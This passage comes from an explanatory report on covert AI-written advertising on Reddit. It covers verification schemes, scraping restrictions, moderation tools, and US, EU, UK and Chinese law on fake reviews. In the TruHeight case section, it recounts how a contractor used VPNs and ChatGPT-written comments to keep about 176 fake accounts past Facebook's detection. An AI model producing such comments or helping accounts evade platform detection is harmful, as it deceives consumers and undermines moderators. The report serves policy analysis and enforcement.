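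This would make bans much more effective. A marketer whom Reddit bans can currently verify a new phone number for about 25 cents and open another account, but under this system the new account would produce the same code as the banned one. Members whom Reddit banned by mistake would have the same trouble getting back in.

| Check | What it shows | Can it limit each person to one account? | Whom it may exclude |
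|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey or Face ID | Somebody unlocked a device | No | People without a suitable device |
| Biometric scan that looks for duplicates | The service hasn't registered this body before | Yes | People who can't or won't have a scan |
| Government ID | Somebody presented a valid document | Yes, if the service tracks repeat use | People without documents |

To verify that users are human, Reddit says it prefers outside services that don't learn a user's Reddit name or tell Reddit who the user is. It is considering World ID, one of the more intrusive options, which Engadget describes as a face-scanning orb company run by Sam Altman. Government ID isn't Reddit's preferred method, but age-verification laws may require it in Britain, Australia and some American states, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

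The privacy objection is particularly strong on Reddit because people use it to confess secrets, ask about sensitive subjects and expose wrongdoing, as Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* points out. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that something had to be done about fake content but that he didn't know how to sell face scanning to Reddit's users. Even with good cryptography, someone with both companies' records could guess that a credential issued at 3:02 belongs to an account verified at 3:04. People with the most to lose from that guess may stop posting.

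Even a system without technical flaws would only make a campaign more expensive. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 machine-written comments from 100 working accounts cost $468. Paying 100 people $5 each to lend their credentials, an invented but plausible price, would raise the total to $968. At a profit of $10 per sale, the campaign would need 97 extra sales to break even instead of 47. That would deter some sellers, but probably not those with expensive products.

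### Making Reddit harder for programs to read

On September 30, 2026, Reddit told moderators it would stop supporting RSS feeds on November 13. RSS lets people follow a site's new posts in a separate reader app. Reddit said programs now commonly use the feeds to copy content in bulk and for other automated abuse. Reddit will also end public access to its API in March 2027, according to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026). Developers can move their apps to a platform Reddit controls, and they have registered more than 14,000 apps and bots for the move.

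These changes could hinder marketing tools that monitor Reddit for keywords, but they are unlikely to stop agents like Astral's, which work through an ordinary browser. They also won't keep planted comments out of ChatGPT or Gemini, whose makers have deals to use Reddit's content, according to Bloomberg. The measures protect Reddit's data from companies that don't pay for it, and any effect on covert advertising is probably a side benefit. In October, Huffman said a related push to make people log in would improve the user experience, strengthen the advertising business and reduce scraping. In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) finds two of these three reasons believable.

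Removing RSS from Reddit also takes a tool away from genuine users. Moderators can receive alerts through the chat service Discord instead, but Reddit told everyone else who uses RSS that "there is no replacement". In *Reddit to Remove RSS*, Tsai (2026) quotes the software developer Jeff Johnson, who planned to leave Reddit and close the forum where he supported his product. Johnson talked to customers there openly as the seller, which is the kind of commercial presence that forums would want to keep.

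Johnson also asked why Reddit didn't just impose stricter limits on how often programs can request a feed. That seems a reasonable alternative, although Reddit's complaint has some basis. Open RSS's *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* concedes that many feed readers check for new posts far more often than necessary.

### What moderators do on their own forums

r/SkincareAddiction bars accounts affiliated with brands from posting, and its moderators usually ban offenders without a warning. They also put the brand's name on a filter list, as they did with Honeydew Labs. The moderators of r/loseit keep a similar list, and Dan, one of them, has found covert advertising there for everything from food-scanning apps to providers of weight-loss drugs.

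A filter that holds back comments mentioning a product's name is suited to covert advertising because a planted comment has to name the product. A seller could misspell the name to get past the filter, but would lose much of the benefit. However, somebody has to notice the brand before it can be filtered, and the seller can start again under another name. The filter also holds back comments from honest customers, which can delay a genuine warning about the product.

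Some forums ban a whole subject. r/biohackers did this with peptides, and r/programming temporarily banned everything related to language models in the spring of 2026. *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era* (Boran, 2026) attributes the r/programming ban to repetitive posts and worsening discussion. Moderators can enforce such a ban without guessing who wrote a post or why, but it stops every member from discussing the subject there.

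The moderators of the music forum r/indieheads instead brought promotion into the open by setting up a verification scheme for record labels. Fans who read about a new record can now take the label's interest into account, and the label still reaches its audience.

The dozens of sign-ups show demand for an honest option, but covert posting may not have declined, since a label could use a verified account and still run a hidden one. The method probably works best when sellers are easy to identify and expect to have another record to promote next year. A peptide shop that can change its name next month has less to gain from a good reputation. In late 2025, Reddit introduced a similar option across the site, with verified profiles for brands, publishers and creators.

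Reddit is also changing the tools that moderators use. Many forums rely on Automod, a program that looks for words and patterns that moderators list. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit plans to replace Automod's enforcement functions with Rules Hub. Moderators will write a rule in plain language, and a language model will judge whether a post violates the rule's intent. They can have the system remove suspected violations or only flag them, according to Horne's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026).

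Rules Hub might catch a sales pitch for a brand that nobody has listed yet. But whether a comment breaks a rule against undisclosed advertising depends on whether someone is paying the author, which the model can't determine from the text. Reddit tested the system in more than 700 communities but doesn't seem to have published its error rate. Constantin reports that new communities, and older ones that have never used Automod, are losing Automod's power to remove posts. Some moderators replied that losing it would lead to more bans.

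Reddit also wants forums to rely less on karma and account age, because these requirements block many genuine newcomers, as Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026) explains. Someone who joins to ask about a rash would find it easier to get help. But marketers would have less need to buy aged accounts, so the change makes sense only if the new systems stop at least as many of them as the old requirements did.

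### The moderators' workload

The most detailed account of moderators' experience with AI content comes from Cornell University. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) interviewed 15 moderators who together oversaw more than 100 subreddits in the summer of 2023. Only three said that AI content had increased their workload, and seven said they saw less AI content after their forum adopted a rule about it. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive doubted that rules would stop everyone, since bots don't read them.

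The researchers deliberately recruited from forums that restricted AI content and conducted the interviews within a year of ChatGPT's release, so three out of fifteen isn't an estimate for Reddit as a whole. At the time, 4 percent of the subreddits they examined had a rule about AI, compared with 20 percent of the largest ones.

A moderator of r/AskHistorians said that people can post generated text much faster than anyone can assess it. At the price given earlier, a marketer can generate 1,000 comments for 25 cents. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to read them.

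Trying to treat users fairly takes moderators even more time. One moderator said the team might watch a suspicious account for a while before acting, and another said they always try to talk to the user. Most of the moderators interviewed trusted their own methods of spotting AI text, but Lloyd and colleagues worry that these methods may be biased against newcomers and non-native English speakers.

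In the interviews, a moderator of r/CryptoCurrency also described an early case of covert advertising, in which promoters used AI to write posts that looked like a member's independent research on a particular coin. The forum at first let people use AI for part of a post if they disclosed it, but many didn't, and the community voted for a ban. A disclosure rule works on a record label that wants to be welcome, but promoters will ignore it when their posts depend on looking independent.

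### How X compares

X relies more on central rules. Its developer policy prohibits automatic replies to random users, identical posts from several accounts, bots that pose as people, and any automation outside its official API, including scripts that control a browser. The last rule would cover an agent like Astral's. The penalty is suspension or a permanent ban for the app, which has little effect on a marketer who never registered one.

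The evidence on how well X controls fake and AI-generated content is mixed. In the Riga test, X removed more than half of the fake engagement within four weeks, one of the better results. But in Pangram's survey, fully AI-generated posts were two to three times as common on X as on Reddit. Most posts on X don't appear in a forum with its own moderators, which may explain part of the difference. The two sites also attract different kinds of writing, and neither figure measures advertising.

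### Who should do the work

Boran argues that volunteers can't be expected to "hold the door" for platforms worth billions, and that the platforms should, for example, limit industrial-scale posting by default. Reddit's licensing income supports her case. Fast Company Middle East cites an analyst's estimate that OpenAI's license could add $40 million to $50 million to the $60 million a year that Google pays. Reddit is also the only party that can compare logins, devices and votes across accounts.

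But chatbots created much of the new incentive to plant comments, and AI companies can change that incentive faster than any moderator can. ChatGPT's use of Reddit shifted sharply within days in August 2026. Willison links the start of that shift to an update that OpenAI said made answers more factually reliable. If chatbots gave less weight to a lone forum recommendation, marketers would have less reason to plant one. That would protect chatbot users, but people reading the forum would still see the comments already there. Technical defenses inside AI search have also performed poorly in tests, so AI companies can't yet solve the problem alone.

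AI companies and Reddit could help each other by sharing what they know. In the Cornell Tech experiment, a small number of threads came up repeatedly for different questions. OpenAI and Google can see which threads their systems retrieve most often, but the moderators of those threads can't. If the companies regularly shared a list, volunteer moderators could check a few dozen old discussions instead of thousands. In return, Reddit could tell the companies that license its content which comments came from suspicious accounts. Existing content deals could be amended to require both. Reddit would have to control who sees the lists, because a marketer with access to one would know where to post.

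## What does the law forbid?

Planting fake customer comments is illegal in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, whether a person or a language model writes them. The laws differ in what they call these comments and in their maximum penalties.

Suppose a skincare company pays an agency to promote its face spray. The agency's software runs 100 accounts on a forum like Reddit and posts 1,000 comments in which invented customers say the spray calmed their skin. No comment mentions the payment.

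| Where | The ban that fits best | Who can be liable | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fake testimonials, under a 2024 federal rule | The agency, and the company if it knew or should have known | $53,088 per violation |
| European Union | False consumer reviews or endorsements, under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Both | Varies by country, but the ceiling must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected when authorities act jointly |
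| United Kingdom | Fake consumer reviews, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Both | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China | False commercial promotion, under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Both | 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000) |

### Review or testimonial?

The American rule, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took effect on October 21, 2024. It treats reviews and testimonials separately. An evaluation counts as a consumer review only if it appears on a website, or part of one, that exists to collect and display reviews, such as a product page on Amazon. A consumer testimonial is a promotional message that people are likely to take for the opinion or experience of someone who has used the product.

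During the consultation, a consumer group asked whether Reddit would count as a review site. The FTC (2024) answered that it would not, because "free-floating consumer statements" on a general forum are not reviews. But it added that such statements might be testimonials, for example when an advertiser has paid for them. The comments about the face spray were paid for, so the rule probably covers them. The FTC also confirmed that the rule covers AI-generated reviews, and the definition of a testimonial does not depend on who or what wrote it.

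The FTC rule attached to the agency's *Warning Letter* (2025) prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. The marketing agency's comments misrepresent all three. The company is liable for causing their publication if it knew or should have known that they were fake.

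A company that asks its agency no questions may still be liable. FTC staff describe warning signs for businesses that pay someone to generate reviews, such as praise that appears too soon after customers received their samples or that describes the wrong product. A company should probably also be suspicious if a spray it has sold to 200 people gets 1,000 enthusiastic comments.

The rule fits some planted comments less well. It covers false claims about experience but not false opinions, so a real person who takes money to call a spray "a good brand" without claiming to have used it may be outside the ban on fake testimonials. An agency employee who tries the spray and describes it accurately hasn't invented anything either. Similarly, Trap Plan's staff had really played the robot game they promoted. However, a separate provision requires a company to make sure that testimonials by its employees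 and agents disclose the connection, and FTC staff count advertising agency employees as agents.

It is less clear whether the rule forbids buying upvotes. It bans buying and selling fake "indicators of social media influence", including likes, when they misrepresent someone's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. An upvote is similar to a like, but it measures the popularity of one comment, so the company could argue that it doesn't indicate the influence of the account or the brand.

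The FTC's older endorsement guides fill some of these gaps. Their section *Disclosure of material connections* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) requires endorsers to disclose any connection to the seller that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. An intermediary such as an agency may be liable for hiring and directing endorsers who fail to do so, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the FTC Act's general ban on deception, so they apply to paid opinions as well as invented experiences.

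The 2024 rule helps the FTC mainly by making it easier to recover money. The FTC could already act against fake customers, as it did against the public relations firm Reverb. But a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its quickest way to recover money, and without a rule it generally has to win an administrative case and then prove fraud or dishonesty in court. Under the rule, it can go straight to court for civil penalties and compensation for injured customers. Only the penalties require proof that the business knew, or that the circumstances implied it knew, that its conduct was deceptive and prohibited.

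The maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation dates from January 2025 and still applies. Agencies normally raise such amounts every year for inflation, but the OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation is missing because of a government shutdown. If a court counted each of the 1,000 comments as a violation, the maximum would be about $53 million. Courts can impose far less and consider a company's ability to pay.

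### TruHeight's 176 bots

The closest real case to the face spray example involves TruHeight, a Nevada company that sells supplements supposed to make children taller. The FTC's *Complaint*, issued in final form in July 2026, alleges that the company obtained about 176 fake Facebook and Instagram profiles and hired a contractor in May 2023 to run them. The profiles commented on TruHeight's own pages and replied to people who had engaged with them. Some comments described customers' supposed experiences with the product.

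Unlike the suspected campaigns on Reddit, this one left emails that show who ordered it and how it worked. One of TruHeight's founders told the contractor to use VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, so that Facebook wouldn't detect the accounts. In October 2023 he complained that Facebook had suspended almost 50 bots in a week and that people were recognizing the others as bots. The contractor replied that ChatGPT was writing the comments, that only about 15 in 100 were being flagged, and that 97 of the roughly 176 accounts still worked, which was "well in-line" with expectations.

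The FTC charged the bot comments under the FTC Act, presumably because the contractor did the work before the 2024 rule existed. The charges under the rule concern later conduct on TruHeight's website, where employees had written five-star reviews and customers received discounts for leaving them. So the case shows that AI-written comments from fake customers can violate American law, but not how the rule applies to a forum. The comments also appeared on pages that TruHeight controlled, where no independent moderator could remove them.

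The company and its two founders settled. The FTC imposed a $4 million judgment but will suspend the rest once they pay $750,000, because they couldn't afford the full amount. The settlement also covers unsupported health claims, so it doesn't show how much of the judgment was for the bots. The complaint doesn't name the contractor as a defendant.

Other enforcement of the rule has mostly concerned ordinary reviews. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes this as the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a supposed home repair business that allegedly employed no technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that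 they accuse it of writing and buying fake reviews and seek civil penalties. Newsroom America reports that in November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over claims that included suppressing negative reviews, though that is a different practice from faking positive ones.

### Can the FTC punish the maker of the tool?

In December 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to ban Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering any tool dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. The agency had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people. About a year later, under a new majority, it withdrew the ban.

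The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for a customer's deception: the supplier provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC concluded that its complaint against Rytr had shown none of these. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC never alleged that anyone published them, and an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. The FTC compared Rytr to the makers of pencils and word processors, which people can also use to write false advertisements.

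The decision's point about missing evidence is convincing, since nobody had shown that any generated review deceived a buyer. The pencil comparison is weaker, because a pencil doesn't supply details of an experience the writer never had, and few honest customers need to generate a thousand reviews. The FTC also had a political reason to reconsider, because the White House had told it to look for past orders that burdened AI companies.

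The withdrawal protects general writing tools more than it does services built to plant comments. ReplyGuy offered to write the comment, supply the account and post it, which is much closer to providing deceptive marketing material. FTC staff also say the 2024 rule, which was not at issue in the Rytr case, can make brokers of fake reviews liable, as well as agencies that write or sell fake testimonials.

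### California's bot law

Since July 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has restricted the use of bots to communicate with people in the state. It is unlawful to use a bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content and encourage a purchase or influence a vote.

The law would probably cover the agency's accounts, because software runs them and the comments are made to look like they come from customers. But the law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated. An employee who has ChatGPT write 1,000 comments and pastes them in by hand is therefore not using a bot, even though the comments deceive readers in the same way.

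Disclosing that the account is a bot also ends liability under this law, even if nobody discloses who is paying for it. The FTC's requirements would still apply to the undisclosed payment. The bot law has no penalty of its own, but public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's general law on unfair competition. AB 410, a bill to amend the bot law, stalled in committee in August 2025, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

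### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned submitting "false consumer reviews or endorsements", or commissioning someone else to submit them, to promote a product. This avoids the American question of whether a forum comment is a review or a testimonial. The agency submitted the comments and the company commissioned them, so the ban covers both. The directive also bans traders from posing as consumers. Its ban on misrepresenting social endorsements fits bought upvotes better than the American wording does. A paid comment that contains nothing false can still be unlawful if it hides its commercial purpose.

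The United Kingdom's current ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025. It defines a fake review as one that is presented as based on a person's genuine experience but isn't, and the definition isn't limited to dedicated review sites. The ban also covers genuine reviews that conceal a payment, and services that help others post fake reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a company broke the law and fine it without going to court, which should make small cases more practical to pursue.

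The EU's AI Act adds less than one might expect. Its transparency duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, although lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market a few extra months to comply with one of them, the duty to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Three of the duties could matter here:

- Developers must mark generated text so that software can recognize it. A mark stored in a file disappears when someone pastes the words into a comment box, though a statistical pattern in the wording may survive.
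- Developers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This could apply to an agency that builds its own agent to chat with forum members.
- Businesses that publish generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A comment about a face spray is unlikely to qualify.

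Breaking these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But the older consumer law is a more direct way to act against the face spray campaign, because a regulator only has to show that the customers were fake, not that AI wrote the comments.

### China

China regulates both covert advertising and AI-generated text. Its Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits a company from misleading people about its products, including through false user reviews, and prohibits others from organizing fake reviews on its behalf. A company and the agency it hired to post fake reviews would each be liable.

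Advertising rules in force since May 2023 also require a visible "advertisement" label on posts that promote a product through a shared experience or review and include a shopping link or another way to buy. Such posts closely resemble the covert advertisements that Zheng and colleagues found on Rednote. A planted comment that only names the product has no link, so this labeling rule may not apply to it, but the general requirement that advertising be recognizable does.

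Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Services that generate text must add a visible notice and put hidden information in the file's metadata. People who post generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and label content as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated, depending on the evidence. These rules apply regardless of commercial interest, so they may require a label on a customer's honest opinion of a product if a chatbot wrote it, but not on paid promotion that a person wrote.

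### Platforms and AI search

The forum itself probably wouldn't be liable for the comments in this example. The American rule applies to testimonials about a business's own products, and Reddit doesn't sell the spray. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In the EU, a forum loses its protection if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act quickly, and a detailed complaint from a moderator or a competitor can give it that knowledge. EU law doesn't require the forum to search every comment for advertising.

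A brand takes on more responsibility when it reuses a comment in an ad. FTC staff explain that a review becomes a testimonial when a business features it in its advertising. If the skincare company put one of its planted comments into a Reddit ad that displays users' praise, it would be publishing a fake testimonial under its own name.

The law is less settled for an AI system that repeats a planted comment. Section 230 protects a service only for information that somebody else provided, and a generated answer is partly the system's own wording. In Germany, the Frankfurt Regional Court refused a medical association an injunction in September 2025 over a Google AI Overview about a surgical procedure, because it found that the answer wasn't false when read as a whole. The association had relied on competition law, and the court left open the possibility that a false overview could violate it.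 The same month, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that taxpayers' money funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated the statement as xAI's own.

Neither case involved planted praise, which is harder to challenge. Campact had a reputation to defend, but false praise for a face spray doesn't defame anyone in particular. An answer that Reddit users recommend the spray may even be literally accurate, since accounts on Reddit did. A competitor that lost sales might have a claim, but suing the company that planted the comments would make more sense.

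### Why enforcement is hard

A regulator first has to find out who paid. The emails were the decisive evidence in the TruHeight case. The FTC can demand a company's records, but it needs some reason to suspect that company beforehand. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a Canadian report on the trade in fake reviews, says the trade is hard to stop partly because sellers use sophisticated methods to avoid detection.

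A regulator may also struggle to get records or collect a fine from an agency abroad. An American company that hires one is still liable for causing the comments to appear. If the company and the agency are both abroad and sell through a website that can change its name, the regulator may be unable to enforce the law against either.

A buyer who wastes $20 on a spray also has little reason to hire a lawyer, and individuals can't sue under the FTC's rule anyway. Competitors can sue for false advertising under a federal law, the Lanham Act, but they face the same problem of proving who was responsible.

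Large penalties could in theory make up for rare enforcement. Suppose the 1,000 comments cost $468, as estimated earlier, and bring in 500 extra sales at a profit of $10 each. The campaign earns $4,532. If being caught costs $750,000, as it did TruHeight, the campaign loses money on average when the chance of being caught is above 0.6 percent. But a company with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the chance would have to exceed 23 percent to make the campaign unprofitable on average. Regulators can partly solve this problem by holding the owners personally liable, as the FTC did with TruHeight's founders.
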